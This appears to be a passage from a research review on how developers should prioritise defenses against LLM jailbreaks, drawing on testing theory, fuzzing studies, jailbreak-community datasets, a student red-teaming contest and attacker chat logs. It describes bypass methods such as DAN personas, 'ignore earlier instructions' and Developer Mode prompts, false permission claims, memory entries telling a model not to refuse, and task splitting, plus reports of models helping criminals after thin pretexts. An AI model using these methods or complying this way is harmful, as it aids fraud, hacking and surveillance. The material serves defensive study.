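*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Some defenses only made the model's gradients useless to an attacker, so standard gradient searches failed even though inputs that fooled the model still existed. The paper's three new attack techniques got past seven of the nine defenses accepted at a major machine-learning conference that year. The paper concluded that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones.

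That standard is demanding, and it doesn't help a developer choose between two weaknesses when there is time to fix only one. To choose, the developer has to forecast $a_f$. Besides last month's count, the developer can consider how much skill, money and time a method takes, whether others can reuse one person's work, and which methods will look attractive after the next patch.

### Rare and severe harm

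Past frequency is an especially poor guide to rare events. If a kind of attack does not appear in $n$ independent conversations, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. After ten million conversations without such an attack, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.3 attempts per million. With a success probability of 0.9 and a harm weight of 1,000, that rate would contribute 270 to $R$, more than ten times the total in the original example. The bound also assumes that whoever checks the logs would recognize such an attack, which is optimistic.

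For harms of this size, the developer cannot wait for a real case and has to start testing from what might work. A search suits this because it can at least estimate $s_f$ for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The severity of an attack also affects how much a developer should be willing to pay for protection. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier with a hardened one that is less accurate in normal use. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening it, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the hardened model errs on attacks only as often as it errs on anything else. If all errors cost the same and training is free, hardening pays when

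$$z < A\,p.$$

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs being attacks, the hardened model has to be at least 94.05% accurate, so there is less than one percentage point to give away. If an error caused by an attacker costs $r$ times as much as an ordinary one, the same assumptions give

$$z < \frac{r\,p\,A}{1 - p + r\,p},$$

and the acceptable loss grows to almost 9 points for $r = 10$ and 48 points for $r = 100$. Raff and colleagues mention loans as a case where the costs could differ by orders of magnitude. An ordinary borrower who gets a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad.

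They still advise most companies against hardened models, because most face few such attacks or can use cheaper safeguards outside the model. For a chatbot, the loss of accuracy corresponds roughly to refusing harmless requests. The formula would justify many unnecessary refusals to prevent the chatbot from helping with a biological weapon, but very few to prevent it from writing a rude poem.

### What software testers learned about frequency

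Software engineers have debated this for decades, usually without assuming an attacker. A 1984 IBM analysis examined whether users of large systems should install fixes for defects that had not yet caused them trouble, given that installing a fix takes work and can introduce new defects. Most of the benefit came from removing a relatively small number of defects that often caused problems. In nine large IBM products, about 0.3% of the defects accounted for about 90% of the downtime. The defects that often caused problems tended to turn up early in the software's life, so later on the typical user did better to wait for a problem and then fix it.

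*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares two approaches to testing. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs at random from the distribution that users will produce and watches for failures. In debug testing, the tester chooses the inputs that seem most likely to cause a failure. Automated searches for jailbreaks are an extreme form of debug testing.

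The model divides a program's failures into regions, each of which is a set of inputs that a single fix would repair. Region $i$ has a failure rate $q_i$, the chance that a random input from real use falls in it, and a detection rate $d_i$, the chance that a debug test does. Testers repair every region they hit. After $T$ tests, the expected probability that the repaired program fails in use is

$$\sum_i q_i (1-q_i)^T \ \text{ for operational testing,} \qquad \sum_i q_i (1-d_i)^T \ \text{ for debug testing.}$$

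In the first sum, the same number determines both how much a region matters and how soon testing finds it. In the second, how much a region matters need not match how soon testing finds it. In what Frankl and colleagues call "the debugger's nightmare," a program has many trivial regions that are easy to detect and one serious region that is hard to detect, so the tester keeps finding and fixing failures while the program hardly improves.

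One of their numerical examples has a program with six failure regions. One region causes a failure in 1% of uses and each of the other five in 0.1%, and the goal is to reduce the total failure rate from 1.5% to 1%. With six tests, a debug tester who is good at finding the small regions has a 50% chance of hitting each of them and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. This tester finds at least one failure 97% of the time, compared with 9% for operational testing, but reaches the target only 4% of the time, compared with 6% for operational testing.

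Debug testing still gives a slightly lower average failure rate, at 1.24% against 1.44%. The example shows that the number of failures found is a bad measure of progress, not that debug testing is useless. A developer that reports thousands of new jailbreaks per week and promptly patches each one could be in the same position as this tester.

The number of tests also matters. Frankl and colleagues hold a tester's total detection rate fixed and ask how best to spread it over the regions. With a single test, all of it should go to the region that fails most often in use. As the number of tests grows, smaller regions should get more weight, and in the limit the best choice is an even spread. Automated search can run many tests, which favors methods such as Rainbow Teaming that cover many kinds of attack, common or not. The argument is weaker if the main limit is the work of patching.

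In the model, worst-case testing is also useful when a failure is very rare in use. Operational tests will almost never hit such a failure, so debug testing is the only hope of finding and removing it. Frankl and colleagues warn that debug tests may target the wrong places and, even if they succeed, cannot demonstrate how reliable the program has become.

Several of the testing model's assumptions don't hold for language models. It assumes that testers recognize every failure, repair the whole region and introduce no new failures, but judges make mistakes, and retraining often repairs a region only partly or affects others. It also counts failures without weighing their consequences, though it can be applied separately to each level of severity. Most importantly, it assumes that the distribution of inputs stays the same after a repair. That is reasonable for an accounting program, whose users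 don't look for a new way to crash it when the old one stops working, but people trying to misuse a language model may look for another way.

### Fuzzers and compiler bugs

Compilers allow a more direct comparison between failures found by machines and failures found by users. A compiler translates source code into processor instructions, and a miscompilation bug makes it silently produce the wrong ones. Fuzzers look for such bugs by feeding a compiler large numbers of randomly generated or altered programs. Shape of Code's *How useful are automatically generated compiler tests?* (2020) observes that these programs are very different from what people write and exercise parts of the compiler that human code seldom reaches. That is a reason to expect the bugs to matter little to people writing ordinary software.

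Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, tested this on Clang/LLVM, a widely used compiler. They studied 27 bugs found by fuzzers, 10 reported by users who had run into them, and 8 found by a verification tool. Developers had already fixed all of these bugs, so the team could build the compiler from just before and just after each fix. They used both versions to compile 309 software packages, about 10 million lines of code in all, and compared the results.

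| | Fuzzer-found bugs | User-reported bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the sample | 27 | 10 |
| Bugs whose faulty code ran while compiling at least one package | 27 | 8 |
| Bugs that changed the output for at least one package | 12 | 2 |
| Share of package builds with changed output | 6% | 2% |
| Test failures in the 309 packages | 1 | 1 |

The fuzzer-found bugs had at least as much impact as the user-reported ones, although neither group had much. Each user-reported bug had affected a real program, but that didn't make it more likely to affect a different one. Marcozzi and colleagues had expected the fuzzer-found bugs to have less impact. They suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed every bug that common code would trigger, leaving only corner cases that users encounter no more predictably than fuzzers do.

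The samples are small, and two of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs account for more than half of the changed builds in their group. The study also found that developers' severity labels were a poor guide to impact. The four bugs labeled serious enough to block a release changed 0.8% of builds, while those labeled "normal" changed 6%.

The programs that exposed these bugs looked nothing like real code, but real code ran into the same bugs. This is encouraging for language models, because gibberish suffixes could expose failures that ordinary prompts also trigger.

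Marcozzi and colleagues' explanation is less encouraging, because it holds only if the common failures are already gone. Chatbots have not reached that stage if criminals can still get what they want with plain sentences, as they did in the logs Cisco Talos collected. The method is also hard to apply to language models. The team could add a warning to the compiler's faulty lines and count how often real code triggered it. A language model has no such lines, so researchers have to infer a shared cause from behavior or from measurements inside the network.

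One bug in the sample, bug 15940, also supports the opposing argument. A fuzzer found it, and it changed none of the 309 packages, so it was harmless by the standard of ordinary use. But other researchers had used it to build a demonstration backdoor, a program written so that the compiler's mistake would create a hidden way in. The bug mattered only to someone who knew about it and had a reason to trigger it, but that person could trigger it every time.

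### Attacks on machine learning before chatbots

Classifiers that detect spam, phishing and malware have faced real attackers for much longer than chatbots have, and researchers developed gradient attacks on such classifiers years before anyone used them on chatbots. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, for signs that anyone outside research had used these attacks. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

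They also got data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of the phishing pages in this group were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

This is decent evidence about what usually gets a phishing page past a detector, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks never happen. The company's experts saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, so they would have missed an optimized page that it confidently passed as harmless. Victims who report an incident may also not know how the attacker did it. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients. As of May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense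 Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited the lack of any concrete evidence that attackers had used gradients to evade network intrusion detectors.

The most likely explanation is the time, labor and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal paid by results might well prefer the third-place team's approach, although a researcher counting queries would rank it lower. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave a cost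 in dollars and none that counted human labor.

Real systems also have more parts than the model under attack. Facebook's spam detection, as the same researchers describe it, passes activity through several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get through all of them. The first layers block attacks on a large scale, including those that depend on many queries, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer gets little feedback. The researchers conclude that developers should estimate the resources each attack requires, including human effort, and protect first against the likely ones.

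Sometimes a gradient attack is the easy option, though. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Gmail's malware detection with Google's permission. Running the best scanners on every attachment would be too slow, so a small neural network called Magika helps identify each file's type and sends the file to a specialized scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters Gmail used, so anyone could calculate its gradients.

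The team adapted GCG, the algorithm behind the gibberish suffixes, to change bytes within a file instead of adding tokens to a prompt. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. A malicious document could then go to a scanner built for another type of file, and the team showed that malware could get through the whole pipeline this way. Fooling the component that chooses the scanner was easier than disguising malware from the right scanner, which normally takes laborious work by an expert.

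Google has since deployed a defense the team developed. Against the new version, an attacker with ample resources has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The attack is still possible, but Nasr and colleagues argue that a practical defense only has to make it hard enough that this component is no longer the easiest one to attack. The study reports no criminal use of the attack before the patch. In terms of the formula, Google reduced $s_f$ for a family whose $a_f$ may have been zero, reasonably expecting that $a_f$ wouldn't stay at zero.

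How far these precedents apply to chatbots depends largely on what makes an attack hard to carry out. In some ways, attacks found by search are more of a worry for chatbots than they were for older systems. A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a classifier, and malware has to keep working after it is changed. A jailbreak typed into a chat window only has to work on the model, so gibberish is no disadvantage unless a filter catches it. Attackers also have easier access to chatbots. In a survey of 271 AI practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, access to models and data was often restricted, and research tended to assume more queries than an outsider could make. By contrast, anyone with an account can query a public chatbot, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute its gradients.

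The harms also differ in how many successes they require. A spammer has to succeed repeatedly to make money, which gives the defender time to notice and respond. Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one good answer, and they still have it after their account is closed.

Other differences make chatbots easier to attack with ordinary language. Anyone who uses a chatbot can write a request, read the refusal and try different wording, whereas few people could improve a malware file by guessing. As long as some plain request works, most attackers have no reason to learn anything more technical. If developers block the plain requests, attackers will have that reason, and the old finding that real attackers don't compute gradients will be less useful for predicting what they do next.

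Attackers may not need gradients. When Apruzzese and colleagues studied phishing pages from 2022, automating an attack generally required programming and some knowledge of machine learning. Model-driven search is cheap and requires neither. An attacker who asks one chatbot to rewrite a request for another is already doing a crude version of this search by hand.

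## Jailbreaks shared in online communities and found in public chat logs

People were revising jailbreaks by hand and passing them on before GCG or PAIR existed. Fortune (2023) reported that they included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. On JailbreakChat, this was also a kind of search, in which many people wrote candidate jailbreaks and visitors scored them by voting. Researchers have collected publicly shared jailbreaks, along with logs of ordinary chats. These collections contain only what people chose to post or let others record.

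### The 2023 collection

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers (chat groups that people join by invitation), three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. The team counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

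The team sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by how closely their wording matched. The paper calls these groups "communities", but they are groups of prompts, not people. More than 90% of them contain fewer than nine prompts.

The eleven larger clusters show the main strategies. The earliest and most widespread contains the original "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompt and its close variants, which include repeated reminders for ChatGPT to stay in character. Prompts in another cluster are about twice as long and add an order to ignore earlier instructions, a claim that "Developer Mode" is on, and a demand that the model make up an answer if it doesn't have one. Others call for two replies, one normal and one from a character who contradicts it, or put the request inside a fictional world. Most of the jailbreaks are close in meaning to ordinary prompts for role-playing games, which makes them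 hard for a filter to single out.

AutoDAN and PAIR produce attacks similar in style to handwritten jailbreaks. But both methods borrow from such jailbreaks, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either would find the new ones people write.

To test the jailbreaks, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited. They combined these 390 questions with five prompts from each large cluster and asked every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests. Because GPT-4 wrote the questions, the test measures how well these real jailbreaks worked but not the harm their users sought.

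GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak, including 97% of those about political lobbying. Jailbreaks raised this to 68.5% on average. They had a much larger effect on questions about illegal activity, raising the rate from 5% to 52% on average and to 100% with the best prompt. Five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of them had been online for over 240 days.

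A jailbreak's popularity was a poor indicator of how well it worked. The team sampled 129 prompts from the small clusters. These prompts had an average success rate of 64.4% on GPT-3.5, only slightly below that of the large clusters, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. A developer who collected only widely copied jailbreaks would have missed them.

### How long the prompts kept working

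Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks against three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023.

| Version | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

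The June update made almost no difference to how well the jailbreak prompts worked. By the November version, most of them failed, and the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak added than the same question asked plainly. It even refused to answer "what is the result of 1 + 1" when the team put that question inside one of the failed prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacts to the jailbreak regardless of the question.

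Small changes in wording weakened the safeguard. Typos in 10% of the words raised the success rate of the most effective prompts from 47.7% to 85.7%, and finding a rewording that worked better than the original usually took fewer than ten attempts. If OpenAI built the safeguard from jailbreaks it had seen in use, it overfitted even though those failures were representative down to the exact text. Taking failures from real users doesn't prevent overfitting by itself.

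### Two million logged conversations

Forums show the jailbreaks that people thought worth posting, while chat logs also include failed attempts and ones nobody would bother to share. In the WildTeaming project, for example, researchers mined such logs for jailbreak tactics to train models on. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) uses chat logs to study how sophisticated jailbreaks are.

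The study combined six public datasets with 2.2 million conversations in all. About 90% come from two collections of general chat, LMSYS and WildChat. The rest come from sources including two public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON and a website where people shared their "wildest ChatGPT conversations".

Software gave each message a toxicity score between 0 and 1. A conversation counted as an attempted jailbreak if the user's side scored above 0.5, and as a successful one if the assistant's side did too. By this rule, about 5% of the conversations were attempts, and a third of the attempts succeeded. In a sample of about 104,000 conversations, the team compared jailbreaks with normal chats on twelve measures of complexity, such as length, variety of vocabulary, and how predictable the text was to a small language model.

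They reported the differences as Cliff's delta. If $X$ is the score of a random message from one type of conversation and $Y$ the score of a random message from another, then

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y),$$

which is 0 when neither type tends to score higher and 1 when the first always does. The mean over all comparisons was 0.016. Ignoring ties, a delta of that size means that the first message scores higher 50.8% of the time. The mean hides some differences, because positive and negative values cancel. Successful jailbreaks were somewhat longer than normal chats (0.20) but less varied in vocabulary (−0.18). Still, the standard deviation was only 0.085, so most of the individual differences were small as well.

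Only WildChat had dates over a long enough period to show a trend. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the toxicity of the assistant's replies fell in a single step in June 2023 ($\delta = -0.217$), which Creo and colleagues attribute to a model update. They conclude that users are stuck at a certain level of sophistication while defenses improve, and that it is a mistake to call this an arms race.

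The toxicity rule can't support that conclusion. It counts swearing at a chatbot over a bad recipe as an attempted jailbreak, and as a successful one if the chatbot swears back. The criminals in the Cisco Talos logs, who mostly typed plain sentences, would probably count as normal users, as would anyone who politely asked for help with a phishing e-mail. Creo and colleagues chose the rule because intent is hard to measure in millions of conversations, but they mainly showed that rude conversations are about as complex as polite ones. In Shen and colleagues' collection, where people had tagged the jailbreaks themselves, the average jailbreak was 555 tokens long, one and a half times the length of other shared prompts.

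### A contest with known goals

A contest removes the need to guess intent, because the organizers set the goals. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to express bias, give dangerous information or reveal a hidden word. The organizers labeled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by technique, often with several labels each.

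Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 dialogues, or 51%. Techniques that set the model's goals against each other, such as telling it to ignore its instructions, appeared in 46%, and disguising the request with codes or misspellings appeared in 10%. Disguised requests succeeded 9.4% of the time, the lowest rate of any family of techniques, compared with 15.1% for impersonation and fiction. Requests that used no technique succeeded 6.4% of the time.

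These proportions are similar to those in the 2023 collection, but the two sets of jailbreaks aren't independent. The students could read the same forums as everyone else, and 22 of their dialogues used DAN prompts. An earlier user study, *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), also found that participants often reused key phrases from known jailbreaks, including the name "DAN". Under the contest's rules, the students had neither the time nor the computing resources to run an optimizer, so the lack of newly optimized attacks is not evidence of what people prefer.

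### Venues and methods since 2023

The places where people share jailbreaks have changed repeatedly. Until August 2023, most of the prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection came from Reddit and Discord. From September on, more than 75% came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users could publish a jailbreak packaged with a model.

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from 13,500 accounts in the 2023 study to more than 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit banned it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that many of the forum's users moved to Discord. At about the same time, X announced terms that forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* cites a 404 Media report about another jailbreaking group, on Telegram.

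Collections of jailbreaks become less complete when users move to closed groups. One of the large clusters of prompts from 2023 took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post the prompts in public, where developers might notice them.

*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent collection of community prompts. The team's software monitored Discord, Reddit, GitHub, X and security forums from January to May 2025 and found 198 distinct prompts, 43% of them on Discord. It didn't cover sites like FlowGPT, so the data can't show whether those sites had declined. The team rewrote each prompt in 71 ways and tested the results on nine commercial models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Opus. About 2% of attempts succeeded. Emotional manipulation was the most successful rewriting, at 4.9%, compared with 2.7% for encoding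 the text in Base64 and 1.2% for shifting the letters along the alphabet.

Persuasion worked better than encoding, which fits the Italian contest, but the researchers rewrote the prompts themselves, so the comparison only partly reflects what communities do. The paper's success rates also don't fit together well. It reports 11% for low-risk prompts and 17% for moderate-risk ones but 2% overall, although every prompt belonged to one of those two groups. The overall rate is still much lower than in 2023, even allowing for different questions and judges.

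Some communities now target image generators. The Star (2025), citing a WIRED investigation, described a Reddit forum, since banned, where users traded ways to make Google's Gemini change the clothes in photos of real women, sometimes to bikinis. One user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to change her clothes, and another replied with a fake. People in such a forum share a harmful goal as well as a technique, so their posts show what harm they want to cause.

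### What people don't post

A collection of posts gives the number of attempts only after a filter that varies by type of attack. If people make $a_f$ attempts with family $f$, and each attempt has a probability $\pi_f$ of ending up in a public post, then the family's share of the collection is proportional to

$$a_f\,\pi_f.$$

The invented example in the previous section had 100 attempts with personas for every 40 with cover stories, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If people post one in 100 of the personas they try but only one in 10,000 of the cover stories, personas will outnumber cover stories in the collection by 250 to 1.

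Jailbreaks shared online probably include more persona prompts and fewer cover stories than the jailbreaks people use in private. A persona prompt works with many requests and is fun to share, whereas a cover story about an authorized security test is dull and fits one purpose. Researchers also remove duplicates, so a prompt that thousands of people paste counts the same as one that nobody copies.

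The people who post jailbreaks are unusual too. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly in mid-2024. About a quarter of them (231) had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. By contrast, Shen and colleagues found only 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak in a year, and 79% of those had posted just one.

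Motives may differ as well. In the survey, 120 of the 231 had wanted specific information, about as many as had done it for entertainment or to test the limits (respondents could give more than one reason). Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a demon and bind it*, starting with those most active in public discussions of jailbreaking, and found that curiosity and fun were the main motives. They describe the activity as non-malicious, which is fair for the people they recruited, but anyone with a criminal purpose had good reason not to take part.

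Many posters want fiction that breaks the rules. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Reddit users who wanted romantic or explicit role-play on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Some complained that new filters blocked even kissing, while others shared screenshots of sexual conversations that the filters should presumably have stopped. A developer may want to prevent such conversations, but giving them the same weight as fraud would distort any estimate of risk.

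None of these studies measures what share of jailbreaks are used to produce sexual fiction, and counting posts wouldn't be enough to find out. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit forums about AI companions, found that sex was the main topic of fewer than 8% of posts about relationships with chatbots. The paper warns that this figure shows what people post about and not how often they have sexual exchanges with chatbots, since users may keep sexual content private.

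Serious offenders are probably the worst represented group in these sources. Some don't need a jailbreak, because they can use a model without safety training. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found websites built on such models that advertise hacking skills and display example prompts like "Write ransomware in Python". Others have a reason to keep a working method secret, since developers read the forums.

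Gasmi and colleagues infer that people keep dangerous jailbreaks secret from their own data, in which no prompt scored above 47 on a risk scale of 0 to 100. This inference is weak because a third of the score measured how widely a prompt had spread, so a dangerous method that few people knew would have lost points.

### Whether optimized strings spread

None of these studies reports an optimized string that spread among hobbyists. Shen and colleagues kept collecting prompts for about five months after the GCG paper appeared in July 2023, and their large clusters consist of readable prompts. They don't describe the 120 small clusters individually, so those could include a few optimized strings. The other studies are less informative on this point. Inie and colleagues call jailbreaking a manual activity, but they finished their interviews before GCG existed. Creo and colleagues' toxicity rule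 could easily miss a politely worded request that ends in gibberish. The 2025 collection draws partly on GitHub, where a string might have come from a researcher rather than a hobbyist.

In 2023, hobbyists had little reason to use optimized strings. GCG's suffixes got GPT-4 to comply with fewer than half of the requests tested, while the best handwritten prompt in Shen and colleagues' tests got it to answer every question about illegal activity, though the two sets of requests differ. People can also edit a readable prompt themselves if a patch blocks it, whereas they have to rerun the optimizer to replace a blocked string.

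Success rates have fallen since then, which makes handwritten prompts less attractive. The Italian contest is a small indication of what people do when optimized strings are available. The students couldn't optimize their own, but the organizers let them try triggers from earlier research, and 51 dialogues relied mainly on these. Twelve succeeded, or 23.5%, the highest rate of any category. With so few dialogues, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, so the lead over impersonation, which had a 15.1% success rate, may be due to chance. DAN prompts, a style that dates from early 2023, succeeded in 7 of 22.

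The students were studying AI and had permission, so their behavior is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would do the same. It does show that people who can't run an optimizer will paste text that one has produced. Creo and colleagues worry about this route in particular, because an attack that laypeople could never have written themselves might spread before developers adapt to it.

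## Incident records, threat reports and attackers' own prompt logs

People who want a model's help with a crime rarely post their methods, but some leave records on their own computers. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log what the user types. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes a large set of these logs that Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines. The logs are more complete than forum posts because they include requests that the model refused and what the attacker tried next.

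### What attackers typed

The Talos researchers found no sophisticated encoding in the logs. Most attackers relied on claims of permission, which needed very little support to work. One operator was building a system to send mass e-mail and had tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that recipients had never signed up and that the subject lines implied they had an account, and it called the plan "phishing-adjacent." When the operator said, without evidence, that the addresses belonged to former users of their own site, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for dataset names that pointed to other companies.

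Other attackers presented break-ins as contests or paid security research. A Chinese-speaking operator told the assistant that the job was a capture-the-flag competition, in which people practice hacking on purpose-built systems. The targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that stream surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions over two long sessions.

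The security company Sysdig saw the same pretext in attack traffic. Two operators attacked the same target with tools that carried the same contest-themed label. They may have worked together or used the same package, but Sysdig thinks it more likely that each had separately used the pretext to ask a language model for help. If so, people come up with the pretext independently, and a developer can't eliminate it by finding one source.

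One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, wrote in the assistant's memory that all targets were approved in advance and that the model should not refuse. This memory carries over between sessions, so the fraudster never had to repeat the claim of permission. An automated search that starts every trial with an empty conversation would not find this kind of attack.

Attackers also split their work into parts that looked harmless. The clearest example is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins without supervision for several months, mostly in Southeast Asia. It divided each operation among more than a dozen AI agents and 15 written playbooks. No agent had the whole plan, and the instructions used neutral language. Biasini reports little or no sign that the models objected. Axios reports that some attackers split tasks by hand, opening a new session partway through.

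Attacks are usually scored by a judge that compares one request with one reply, which can miss attacks that split a request into smaller tasks. If an attacker splits a request into 15 tasks and the judge looks at each one separately, all 15 replies may count as harmless even though the attacker gets everything they wanted. A search that relied on this judge would score the attack zero and discard it. The search could find such attacks only if the judge looked at the combined output.

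Models sometimes refused. When an operator working in Brazilian Portuguese asked for help running an exploit against a production website, the model refused to help without written authorization. In other conversations, the same operator only had to say "it's my own site" to get help with password attacks. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe apps on Telegram, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes another case, in which a model objected to building tools for knocking websites offline, but only after it had supplied the basic functions. The operator eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

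Getting the model to comply did not always lead to harm. The password attacks made about 1.9 million guesses without a successful login. A French-speaking operator with moderate skills used an assistant to turn public research on a software flaw into an automated pipeline, which apparently collected data from 54 targets. A judge could mark the model's help as a success in both cases, but the harm weight $h_f$ would be very different.

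A patch that made the model refuse everyone who claimed to have permission would also block honest users. One workspace in the logs belonged to someone taking part in a private bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and the Talos researchers thought this person was legitimate. The instructions listed the permitted targets and the payment for each class of flaw, and the model helped produce more than 40 findings.

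These prompts look more like the output of model-driven search than like gibberish suffixes. The instructions for PAIR's attacker model already suggested role-play and appeals to authority. But PAIR is designed to get one forbidden answer with one message, while many of these operators built working systems over long sessions and explained themselves only when the model objected.

### How actors in the threat reports got help

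Developers see misuse in their own traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on another's output to copy its abilities). The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini and investigations of break-ins.

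Both reports describe what attackers did with the models in more detail than how they got the models to cooperate. The table gives examples where the method of getting cooperation is reasonably clear. The last two come from Google and the rest from Anthropic.

| Actor | Route to the model's help | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | No bypass described | Claude did most of the engineering for a national phone-surveillance platform |
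| Political marketer in Kenya | Asked openly for posts that would look spontaneous | Claude wrote them in batches of 50 |
| Contractor monitoring public opinion for Chinese officials | Told Claude to act as a government analyst | Claude turned 15 to 30 or more articles a day into briefings |
| Chinese user linked to a police academy | Tried again after a refusal | Claude produced guidance that named ten citizens to target for "control" |
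| Company selling election manipulation in Malaysia | Negotiated milder wording after refusals | The work continued |
| Dating-app studio | Disguised the fraud as ordinary companion role-play | Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
| Iranian malware developer | Split the work into harmless-looking web tasks | Claude refused less consistently than when the requests were openly malicious |
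| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Hid the purpose and split the work across sessions | Safeguards blocked many requests but not all |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek, Chinese AI companies | Used a technical method to recover Claude's hidden reasoning | They collected the reasoning to train their own models |
| UNC2814, a hacking group | Told Gemini to act as a security expert | It used the answers for research on flaws in routers and other devices |
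| PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones | Gave Gemini a harmless persona, fixed in the malware's code | Gemini chose where the malware should tap and swipe |

Anthropic's report doesn't describe a pretext or jailbreak for any of the six hacking groups it profiles. They may have used one that Anthropic didn't mention, but much of what they wanted was ordinary engineering. For example, Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from two Iranian surveillance units, but it complied with many of their requests for software, which they then used to identify and profile people.

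Most automated searches can't find this kind of failure because they start from a list of requests that the model refuses. If an attacker describes the job as a browser extension or a database, the model may agree to do it. In Piet and colleagues' terms, such an attack has no exploit, only a payload that looks like normal work. The relevant test measures whether the developer can recognize the attacker's purpose from the rest of the conversation, the account's history or the customer's identity.

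Biology raises the same problem. Two researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and Anthropic's classifier largely let them continue. Anthropic had designed it to allow such work, because the classifier was meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons and the same work could lead to medicines. Anthropic could not have identified trustworthy users from a list of jailbreaks, even a representative one, and it concluded that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

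The Iranian malware developer's case is one of the few with a refusal rate for plain requests. Claude refused nine out of ten that were openly malicious. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success, though refusals of similar requests are probably correlated, which would lower the chance. Even so, a persistent user may not need a clever method to get past a model that refuses most of the time.

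PROMPTSPY is unusual because its persona was part of the malware's code. Different phones would have sent Gemini nearly the same opening text, so a filter that recognized the wording could have stopped many uses at once. A narrow patch like this can block a large share of attacks when attackers distribute a fixed prompt, but it would work less well against people who type their own cover stories, because they can reword them after a refusal.

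### Who uses technical methods

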